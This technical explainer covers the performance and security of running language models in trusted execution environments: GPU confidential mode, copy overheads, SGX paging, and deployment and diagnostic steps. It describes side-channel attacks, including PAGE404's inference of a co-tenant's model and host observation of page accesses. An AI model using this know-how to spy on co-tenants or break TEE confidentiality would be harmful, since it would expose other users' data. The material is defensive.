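NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Its Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300 for data centres and the RTX PRO 6000, which uses a different kind of memory.

The main improvement in Blackwell is encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper, NVLink traffic is unencrypted. A customer who wants several confidential Hopper GPUs has to take all eight in a server, along with the four switches that connect them, so that no other customer shares the links. On Blackwell, the host can divide a server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers.

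The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, but sources disagree about whether Blackwell's data-centre GPUs do. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 does, but they had no B100 to test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the data in GPU memory as encrypted, but it did not examine security. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), citing an earlier security analysis, reports that firewalls protect the memory without encrypting it. In its B300 tests, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its ordinary speed and a memory test at 91%, which is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it. NVIDIA does state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips.

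Another planned improvement would remove the bounce buffer. With a standard called TDISP, a virtual machine can accept a GPU as trusted and let it access private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the connection. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this, but the processor, firmware and drivers must support it too. The white paper describes the feature as available in one passage and as a future option in another. Both 2026 studies still used bounce buffers.

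NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that a whole rack of its next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs runs almost as fast with encryption as without it. The independent measurements below cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

| | H100 and H200 | B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Firewalled, not encrypted | Firewalled, sources disagree on encryption |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
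| Confidential groups of GPUs | One, or all eight | One, two, four or eight |
| Copies to and from the processor | Bounce buffer | Bounce buffer in the tests, direct transfer planned |

### The time to copy weights and cache

The table applies measured copying rates to Llama 2 7B's 13.5 GB of weights and the 2 GiB cache of one full-length conversation. The H100 rates come from *PipeLLM* and the others from Yin and Wang.

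| GPU | Mode | Rate | 13.5 GB of weights | 2 GiB of KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Ordinary | 55.31 GB/s | 0.24 s | 0.04 s |
| H100 | Confidential | 5.83 GB/s | 2.3 s | 0.37 s |
| H200 | Ordinary | 55.32 GB/s | 0.24 s | 0.04 s |
| H200 | Confidential | 10.03 GB/s | 1.3 s | 0.21 s |
| B300 | Ordinary | 55.48 GB/s | 0.24 s | 0.04 s |
| B300 | Confidential | 11.26 GB/s | 1.2 s | 0.19 s |

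Asad and Grunseid measured a copy speed of about 10 GB/s on a B200, although one passage of their paper gives 3.5 GB/s. They found that the software encrypts the data for each GPU on a single processor core, which can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, so a faster GPU doesn't copy much faster. The difference in copy speed between the H100 and the H200 may also come from the processor or the software, since the two GPUs belong to the same generation.

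These times are acceptable for loading a model once, but not for loading it for every token. On a B300, copying all the weights would take 1.2 seconds per token. Reading them from GPU memory, at the 2,879 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured in confidential mode, would take 5 milliseconds. Even if only a tenth of the weights had to stay outside GPU memory, copying that tenth would add 0.12 seconds to each token.

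This is still much faster than SGX page swapping, which would take about 33 seconds per token for the same model. The serving software chooses what to move and can copy large blocks without a page fault for each 4 KiB. It also doesn't have to write weights back, because the virtual machine can keep its copy.

The advantage disappears with very small copies. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.64 GB/s for 64 MB pieces but only 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB pieces. At the lower rate, copying Llama 2 7B would take 104 seconds, about three times as long as with SGX. The slowdown matters for programs that use NVIDIA's unified memory, which automatically moves pages between processor and GPU. In confidential mode, these pages also pass through the bounce buffer encrypted.

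### Switching between models

An operator with many models and few GPUs may have to load a different model every few minutes. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied this on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Their virtual machine served Llama-3.1-8B (16 GB), Gemma 7B (17 GB) and Granite 7B (27 GB), and held only one on the GPU at a time. In 20-minute runs, they tested three patterns of request arrivals and compared several ways of grouping requests into batches.

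Loading took significantly longer in confidential mode, while unloading took at most 0.01 seconds in either mode. At the H100 rates above, copying the weights alone would take 2.8 to 4.6 seconds in confidential mode and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds otherwise.

Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode. With a 40-second deadline, the system completed 50% of requests in time in confidential mode and 70% without it. With an 80-second deadline, it completed more than 90% in both modes. The GPU processed each batch equally fast in both modes, so the difference in throughput came from loading.

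The three models total 60 GB and could have shared the GPU, leaving less room for the KV cache. The results therefore apply to an operator whose models don't fit in GPU memory at the same time.

Inefficient software can slow loading far more than encryption does. Yin and Wang tested three loaders on a B300 GPU in confidential mode, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 59 GiB of weights. The default loader in vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 287 seconds, a rate of about 0.2 GB/s. Another existing loader took 36 seconds. Their own loader took 8.4 seconds by copying through several independent GPU sessions that it had prepared in advance. The 34-fold slowdown reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between vLLM's default loader and Yin and Wang's, not the slowdown caused by confidential mode.

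### Bringing back the KV cache

A server can also run short of GPU memory even when the model fits, because each conversation adds to the KV cache. It may then move the cache of a waiting conversation to the processor's memory and bring it back later.

Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 with a 3-billion-parameter model, restoring 1.1 GiB of cache for each request. The time to first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode. At the measured rates, slower copying accounts for about 84 milliseconds of the increase. Most of the rest arose because vLLM's scheduler starts several copies at once, but confidential mode handles copies within one GPU session one after another, so they delayed each other. Turning off concurrent copying reduced the time to 413 milliseconds.

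Moving less data also helps. In one test on an RTX PRO 6000, vLLM was set to save only the parts of the cache that had come up at least twice. This reduced the data moved out of the GPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and made the first token arrive three times as fast.

### PipeLLM's encryption ahead of need

*PipeLLM* measured how much swapping slows language models on a confidential H100 with 80 GB of memory. Meta's OPT-66B needs 132 GB for its weights, so the software had to keep some of them in the processor's memory. Throughput fell by up to 88.2% compared with the same setup in ordinary mode. Copying speed fell by only slightly more, which shows that throughput depended almost entirely on copying. OPT-30B fits on the GPU, but swapping its KV cache reduced serving capacity by up to 52.8%.

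Normally, the driver encrypts data only when a program requests a copy, and the GPU waits for it. PipeLLM predicts the next request and encrypts the data while the GPU is still computing. Predictions are easy for a dense model because its layers always run in the same order. PipeLLM can also recognize the simple rules vLLM follows when it swaps parts of the KV cache.

Each encrypted message is tied to the next number in the count, so one wrong guess can make several pieces of encrypted data unusable. Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted layers 5, 6 and 7 with the numbers 41, 42 and 43. If the program skips layer 5, the GPU's next number is still 41, so it would reject layer 6. PipeLLM can send an empty message to use up number 41, which makes layers 6 and 7 valid again. If the program requests the same layers in a different order, PipeLLM can rearrange the requests. It encrypts the data again only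 when these repairs fail.

With PipeLLM, the throughput loss was below 19.6% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. It needs no changes to the hardware or the serving software. But the GPU must have enough work while the processor encrypts, so the method should help more with large batches than with a single user. Transfers would also be harder to predict for mixture-of-experts models.

### Why little is lost when everything stays on the GPU

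Once the weights and cache are on the GPU, little data has to cross the bounce buffer. For 128 conversations, the GPU returns about 512 bytes of new tokens per step. This explains why Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of only 4% to 8% on an H100.

The remaining slowdown comes mostly from a fixed delay for each command or small copy. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU a command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 otherwise. In their simulation of a decoding step, the processor sent 181 separate commands, and confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one group, the step took only 4% longer. Larger batches also reduce the slowdown, since the delay stays about the same while the GPU does more work per step.

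They roughly predict the slowdown by multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds. For the 181 commands, this gives 2.2 milliseconds, but the simulated step slowed by 3.7 milliseconds.

The choice of serving software can affect speed more than the encryption does. With an unmodified version of SGLang, another serving program, Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on a confidential B200. SGLang normally reads back each new token while the GPU starts on the next, but in confidential mode it had to wait for each copy to finish. Moving this wait to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

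Yin and Wang found a similar problem in vLLM on the B300. Turning off the overlapping copies recovered 57% of the lost throughput, and a patch that moved the wait to a separate thread did better with many conversations. In their table, the patch reaches 92% of the unprotected throughput, which closes only about half the gap, although they say it closes up to 92% of the gap.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies sell confidential computing and have an interest in small losses, which is a reason for caution, but both papers also report large losses with standard software.

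### Models spread over several GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU is better split across several GPUs than kept partly in the processor's memory. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in a confidential virtual machine, 45 times the rate from the processor. Splitting the model also moves much less data than swapping, because each GPU keeps its share of the weights and sends only intermediate results. If the GPUs combine results twice in each layer, Llama 2 70B requires about 2.5 MiB of this traffic per token, compared with 138 GB of weights.

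Encrypting NVLink slows it down. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured 11% to 18% less bandwidth for direct copies, and small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They report a 10% loss for the operation that combines results from all the GPUs, but the rates they give, 156 GB/s with encryption and 185 GB/s without, amount to a 16% loss.

The effect on a complete model is usually smaller, because the GPUs spend most of their time computing or reading their own memory. Asad and Grunseid ran the 4-bit version of MiniMax-M2.7 with 32 conversations at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight and sent less encrypted traffic.

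With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. Prefill makes up more of the work when answers are short, and during prefill the GPUs have to exchange results for the whole prompt at once.

This model takes 140 GB and a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so a single GPU could hold it with about 43 GB left for the KV cache. There would then be no NVLink traffic to encrypt, but one GPU would probably serve fewer tokens per second than several.

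Confidential mode makes data transfer between GPUs in different servers much slower because the data has to go through the processors. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between rented H100 machines, compared with 40 GB/s without confidential mode.

Sharing a Blackwell server also requires some trust in the host. Yin and Wang point out that the host runs the software that sets up the NVLink switches. A customer can verify the GPUs, but not this software or the routes it has programmed.

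### PAGE404 and what page migration reveals

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that moving pages between processor and GPU can reveal what another customer is running. The attack targets NVIDIA's GH200, which links an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU so that the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often it does so, and after 256 accesses to a 64 KB page, the driver moves the page into GPU memory.

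The GH200 can be divided among customers, but they all share one set of counters, which can track only around 360 to 380 pages. A spy can access its own page 254 times, wait, and then access it twice more. If the page doesn't move, another program's accesses have probably pushed out the spy's counter. The spy can also time its own page moves, because the shared driver responds more slowly when it is busy with someone else's work.

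The researchers used the timing method to identify which language model another customer was running, with around 90% accuracy or more. They also estimated the number of tokens it processed, with an average error of 4.6, but did not recover any text. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, partly because the leaked information is coarse.

The attack does not show that confidential GPUs leak in this way. In the researchers' threat model, customers' workloads run in containers that share a GPU driver, not in confidential virtual machines. Confidential mode also requires an Intel or AMD processor, according to NVIDIA's white paper, and the GH200 has an Arm processor. In confidential mode, each GPU belongs to one virtual machine with its own driver, so another customer has no shared counters or driver to exploit.

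The host, by contrast, can see the bounce buffer and could observe when data moves and how much. This could reveal when a conversation pauses and resumes, or which expert a program loads if the experts differ in size. These are deductions from the design, and *PAGE404* doesn't test them. Keeping the weights and cache on the GPU would remove this source of information as well as the delay.

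## Choosing a deployment and checking it

If the whole model fits in the protected memory of one processor or GPU, the operator should keep it there. The other designs are for machines with too little memory, and each is either slower or less secure. An operator can make most of this choice by calculation before renting or buying anything.

### The order of decisions

1. Decide who the attacker is and what is secret. If the attacker can open the machine, SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are all inadequate, because cheap devices on the memory bus have defeated them. If the attacker controls only the host's software, they are suitable. If the prompts are secret, the tokenizer, the embedding lookup and the choice of output token also need data-oblivious code, however much memory the machine has.
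2. Calculate the memory budget for the longest context and the largest batch that the software will accept. An average conversation is the wrong basis, because one long conversation can start the swapping.
3. Find out how much protected memory is free on one processor or GPU after other enclaves and virtual machines have taken their share.
4. If the budget fits, load the whole model. If it doesn't, try 8-bit or 4-bit weights, then a larger machine or several GPUs.
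5. If the model fits but other programs need the memory between requests, load the weights once per request, as TZ-LLM does.
6. If the weights never fit all at once, divide the bytes to reload by the loading rate and by the number of tokens that share a pass. Weight streaming is an option only if users can accept that time per token.
7. Consider partial shielding if the weights are public and only the prompt is secret, or if the secret is a small addition to a public model. An owner who wants to hide a whole model has no method with a security proof at this point, and should choose a smaller model.

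SGX adds two easily missed items to the memory budget. Gramine's *Performance tuning and analysis* explains that the standard C library reserves 64 MiB for each thread that allocates memory, and that the first version of SGX must back this with real memory immediately. With 32 threads, that takes 2 GiB. Setting MALLOC_ARENA_MAX to 1 in the manifest, Gramine's configuration file, avoids most of this overhead. Gramine also creates a new enclave for every process, and enclaves can't share memory. A serving program that starts four worker processes, each with its own copy of Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, therefore needs 54 GB for the weights instead of 13.5 GB.

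### A 7-billion-parameter model with 90 MB

On an old client processor with 90 MB of usable protected memory, Llama 2 7B fails at the fourth step. Its weights take 3.4 GB even at 4 bits, so less than 3% of them fit. With ordinary page swapping, each token takes about 8 seconds and a 200-token answer takes 27 minutes. Streaming the weights at MLCapsule's loading rate reduces this to 4.6 seconds per token, or 15 minutes for the answer. A 500-token conversation also needs 262 MB of KV cache, which adds about 0.4 seconds per token with streaming and 0.6 seconds with swapping.

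Masking the inputs and sending the matrix products to a GPU would be much faster, because only about 8 MiB per token crosses the boundary. The enclave would still have to load the KV cache to compute attention, so with a 500-token context, each output token would take roughly half a second plus the GPU's time. This approach exposes the weights, so it suits only a public model with a secret prompt.

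A smaller model is the more realistic choice. At about 0.6 bytes per parameter, TinyLlama-1.1B occupies 0.66 GB, and streaming it would take 0.9 seconds per token.

With page swapping, the host can narrow each token down to about two candidates. Streaming the embedding table in a fixed order prevents that, but the host can still count the output tokens and try single-stepping to recover the weights.

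### A 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters on a phone

Llama 3 8B at 0.6 bytes per parameter takes about 4.8 GB. The cache for 4,096 tokens adds 0.5 GB, and the program and activations add perhaps 0.3 GB, for a total of about 5.6 GB. The 16 GB phone that Wu and colleagues examined had roughly 7 GB free just after it started. The model fits, but it leaves only about 1.5 GB for the user's apps, so loading the weights once per request is better than reserving the memory permanently.

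Reading 4.8 GB from flash storage at 2 GB per second takes 2.4 seconds, so the first token after a cold start takes at least that long. With a 512-token prompt, the computation takes longer than 2.4 seconds, and most of the loading happens while it runs. These times are extrapolations, because Wang and colleagues measured 8-bit models. After the first token, decoding should run within about 5% of its unprotected speed.

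In this design, swapping would mainly affect ordinary apps, because Linux has to move or evict their data to make room for the model. If 1 GB of the weights still didn't fit, reloading it would add half a second to every token.

Ministral 3 8B accepts a context of 256K tokens, but on this phone its cache would use up the free memory at about 15,000, so the software has to enforce a lower limit.

The remaining leaks are the same as TZ-LLM's: matrix sizes, the timing of protected jobs, and the weights if someone physically opens the phone.

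### A 70-billion-parameter model on a server

Suppose Llama 2 70B has to serve 32 conversations of 4,096 tokens each. The 16-bit cache takes 43 GB, and the weights take another 138 GB at 16 bits or 69 GB at 8 bits. The table compares these requirements with the hardware from the earlier measurements. The last column gives the time to read the weights and cache once, which the model does to generate one token for each conversation. It excludes TEE overhead, and the B200 figure uses the card's rated memory speed of about 8 TB per second.

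| Hardware | Weights | Weights and cache | Capacity | Shortest time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor of a two-socket server | 8-bit | 112 GB | 275 GB | 0.36 s |
| Both processors | 16-bit | 181 GB | 550 GB | 0.29 s |
| One H100 NVL | 8-bit | 112 GB | 94 GB | Does not fit |
| One B200 | 8-bit | 112 GB | 183 GB | 0.014 s |

With both processors, TDX adds 12% to 24% overhead and SGX adds up to 230%, so a model that needs both should run in TDX. On one processor the overhead is smaller, but the model can use only half of the server's memory bandwidth. For a single user, generating each token then takes at least 230 milliseconds with 8-bit weights, which exceeds the 200-millisecond target that Chrapek and colleagues set. With 4-bit weights, the minimum is about 140 milliseconds. An operator who cares more about total throughput can run a separate copy of the model on each processor.

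The H100 has 25 GB left for the cache after loading 8-bit weights, enough for 18 of the 32 conversations. The software would have to swap out the others, and bringing one back takes about 0.23 seconds in confidential mode. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves it to 21.5 GB, so all 32 conversations fit, leaving 3.5 GB for everything else.

Keeping 16-bit weights on this card would be a mistake, because at least 44 GB would stay in CPU memory and copying it would take 7.5 seconds for every step. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier research in which CPUs with AMX were faster than GPUs once part of a model had to stay in CPU memory. They expect the gap to be larger in confidential mode.

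None of these options hides the prompt from a host that monitors the tokenizer's page accesses. On a GPU, the host can also see how much data moves and when.

### Comparing the enclave with the EPC

An SGX enclave can be larger than the physical EPC, which Gramine describes as only an optimization. An enclave that exceeds the EPC therefore starts without an error message and then swaps. If the enclave is too small for the program, the program tends to crash.

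The sgx.enclave_size setting in the manifest gives the enclave's configured size. Gramine's is-sgx-available tool reports how much EPC the machine has. Linux reports the EPC for each processor separately in /sys/devices/system/node/nodeX/x86/sgx_total_bytes, where X is the node's number. The per-processor figure is more useful on a two-socket server, because a model can fit in the machine's total EPC but not in the EPC of one processor. If the configured size exceeds the EPC, swapping is possible but not certain, since the program may never use the excess.

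The operator sets a confidential virtual machine's memory size in the QEMU or libvirt configuration. Inside the guest, the command "free" shows how much memory is available.

### Counting faults and exits

When the EPC runs out, a Linux kernel thread called ksgxd moves enclave pages to ordinary memory. If "top" shows ksgxd using processor time while the model runs, the kernel is probably evicting pages from some enclave on the machine. The Linux kernel documentation lists no counter for evicted enclave pages. A tool called sgxtop shows paging statistics, but it needs a modified version of an older driver.

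Gramine's counters are more precise. With sgx.enable_stats set to true, Gramine prints counts of enclave entries, exits and signals when the program ends. EENTER and EEXIT count planned entries and exits, mostly for system calls. AEX counts the times an interrupt or a fault forced the processor out of the enclave, and swapping increases this total. A program that only prints "Hello world" had 201 of these exits, so the total is hard to interpret without a baseline.

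To get a baseline for asynchronous enclave exits (AEX) per token, one can run the same prompt twice, with 10 and 20 output tokens, and divide the difference in AEX by 10. Linux interrupts each core about 250 times a second, which causes about 1,200 exits per token with 32 threads and 0.15 seconds per token. If Llama 2 7B at 16 bits were thrashing, it would have more than 3 million exits per token. The `perf stat` command can confirm the result by counting the process's page faults.

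These tests should use invented prompts. Gramine's profiler, for example, works only on debug enclaves, whose memory the host can read.

In a TDX or SEV-SNP guest, ordinary Linux tools can show whether the guest is swapping or rereading the model from disk. The `si` and `so` columns of `vmstat` show data being read from and written to swap. They can stay at zero while the model is reloading, because some inference programs map the model file into memory, and Linux can drop those pages and read them from the file again without using swap. The `pgmajfault` counter in `/proc/vmstat`, which counts page faults that needed a disk read, increases in both cases. Turning swap off with `swapoff -a` makes a shortage of memory more obvious, but doesn't stop Linux from dropping pages of a mapped file.

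### Finding the limit, and sharing it

The next test is to raise the context length and batch size step by step until latency jumps. The operator should calculate beforehand where to expect the jump. Suppose Llama 2 7B has 16 GB of EPC and its program takes 0.5 GB. After the weights are loaded, 2 GB remains for the cache, enough for about 3,800 tokens across all conversations. Latency should rise gently up to that point, then jump from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds per token. If the jump comes earlier, either the calculation omitted some memory use or another enclave is using the EPC.

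For this reason the test has to be repeated with the machine's other enclaves running. Linux control groups limit how much ordinary memory a container may use, but Huang (2024) explains that they can neither limit nor count EPC memory, and proposes a separate EPC limit for each group of processes. As of Linux 6.18-rc2, the resources listed in Sharma's *Miscellaneous cgroup controller* include the keys for SEV and TDX guests but not the EPC. With that kernel, one customer's enclave could make another's thrash even if both stayed within their ordinary memory limits.

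Separate virtual machines avoid this, because Linux does not take back the EPC it has given to a KVM guest. On a server with 64 GB of EPC, two guests with 24 GB each would leave 16 GB for enclaves on the host, whether or not the guests used their share.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every token takes seconds or longer | The weights don't fit | AEX per token, ksgxd, major faults in a guest |
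| Steadily slow, with few faults | The software isn't using the processor's fast instructions, or runs too few threads | Gramine's processor settings and environment variables |
| A sudden jump as conversations grow | The KV cache has used up the remaining memory | Tokens in all conversations at the time of the jump |
| A sudden jump under a constant load | Another enclave has started | The same test with the other enclaves stopped |
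| Slow only on two sockets | Data in the wrong processor's memory | The same test on one socket |
| Slow first token, normal speed afterwards | Loading, or the first use of new pages | A second request right after the first |

Steady slowness often has causes other than memory. Gramine warns that some libraries fail to detect the processor's vector instructions inside an enclave and then run 10 to 100 times more slowly. Setting `sgx.cpu_features.avx = "required"` may fix this. Gramine also hides environment variables from the program by default, including `OMP_NUM_THREADS`, which sets the number of threads. On some workloads, replacing one threading library reduced PyTorch's overhead in SGX from 25% to 8%.

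For the two-socket problem, Gramine's guide recommends starting the program with `numactl --cpunodebind=0 --membind=0`, which keeps its threads and memory on one processor. TDX ignored such bindings in tests by Chrapek and colleagues, so a TDX guest should be small enough to fit on one socket. For SEV-SNP, the guest's policy, a list of conditions the firmware enforces, has a SINGLE_SOCKET option.

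Building the enclave can slow startup. Intel explains that the processor copies pages in one at a time and hashes them in 256-byte pieces. Hashing all 13.5 GB of Llama 2 7B this way would take 53 million steps. Gramine's sgx.preheat_enclave setting moves the first page faults to startup so they don't delay the first user. This setting only makes sense if the whole enclave fits in the EPC and the enclave doesn't add memory while it runs.

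### What attestation shows about memory

All these counters come from the host or from a test that the operator runs, so a remote customer can't rely on them. Attestation gives her much less information about memory than about code. An SGX measurement covers the enclave's initial contents and size, but not the size of the EPC, the number of other enclaves or the number of pages the host has evicted, so an enclave has the same measurement whether it fits in the EPC or thrashes. TDX's measurements likewise cover what the guest loaded, but not whether its pages have stayed in memory.

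SEV-SNP comes closest to a guarantee against swapping. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the firmware can swap out a guest's pages, but Singh's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) driver interface*, a Linux header file, lists a policy option named PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE. The header doesn't define the option, but the name suggests that it prevents the firmware from swapping out the guest's pages. The attestation report includes the guest's policy, so a customer could check that the option is on. The oldest supported firmware doesn't accept the option, so some servers will not offer it.

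Even then, she would know only that the firmware had not swapped pages for the host. The guest's own operating system could still swap pages to its virtual disk, unless the measured software turns swapping off. The host could also observe page accesses by blocking pages in place.

A customer can check for heavy page swapping, which attestation doesn't reveal, by timing the responses. If Llama 2 7B runs in an SGX enclave at 0.15 seconds per token, and a fault takes about 10 microseconds, there is time for at most 15,000 faults per token, or 61 MB of swapped pages, though several threads faulting at once could raise this somewhat. The 13.5 GB of weights therefore can't be passing through the EPC for every token. But a fast response doesn't rule out a host that is watching page accesses, because the SparSEEty attack needed only 108 faults per token, which would take about a millisecond. To guard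 against such an attack, the customer has to check that the attested software is data-oblivious.
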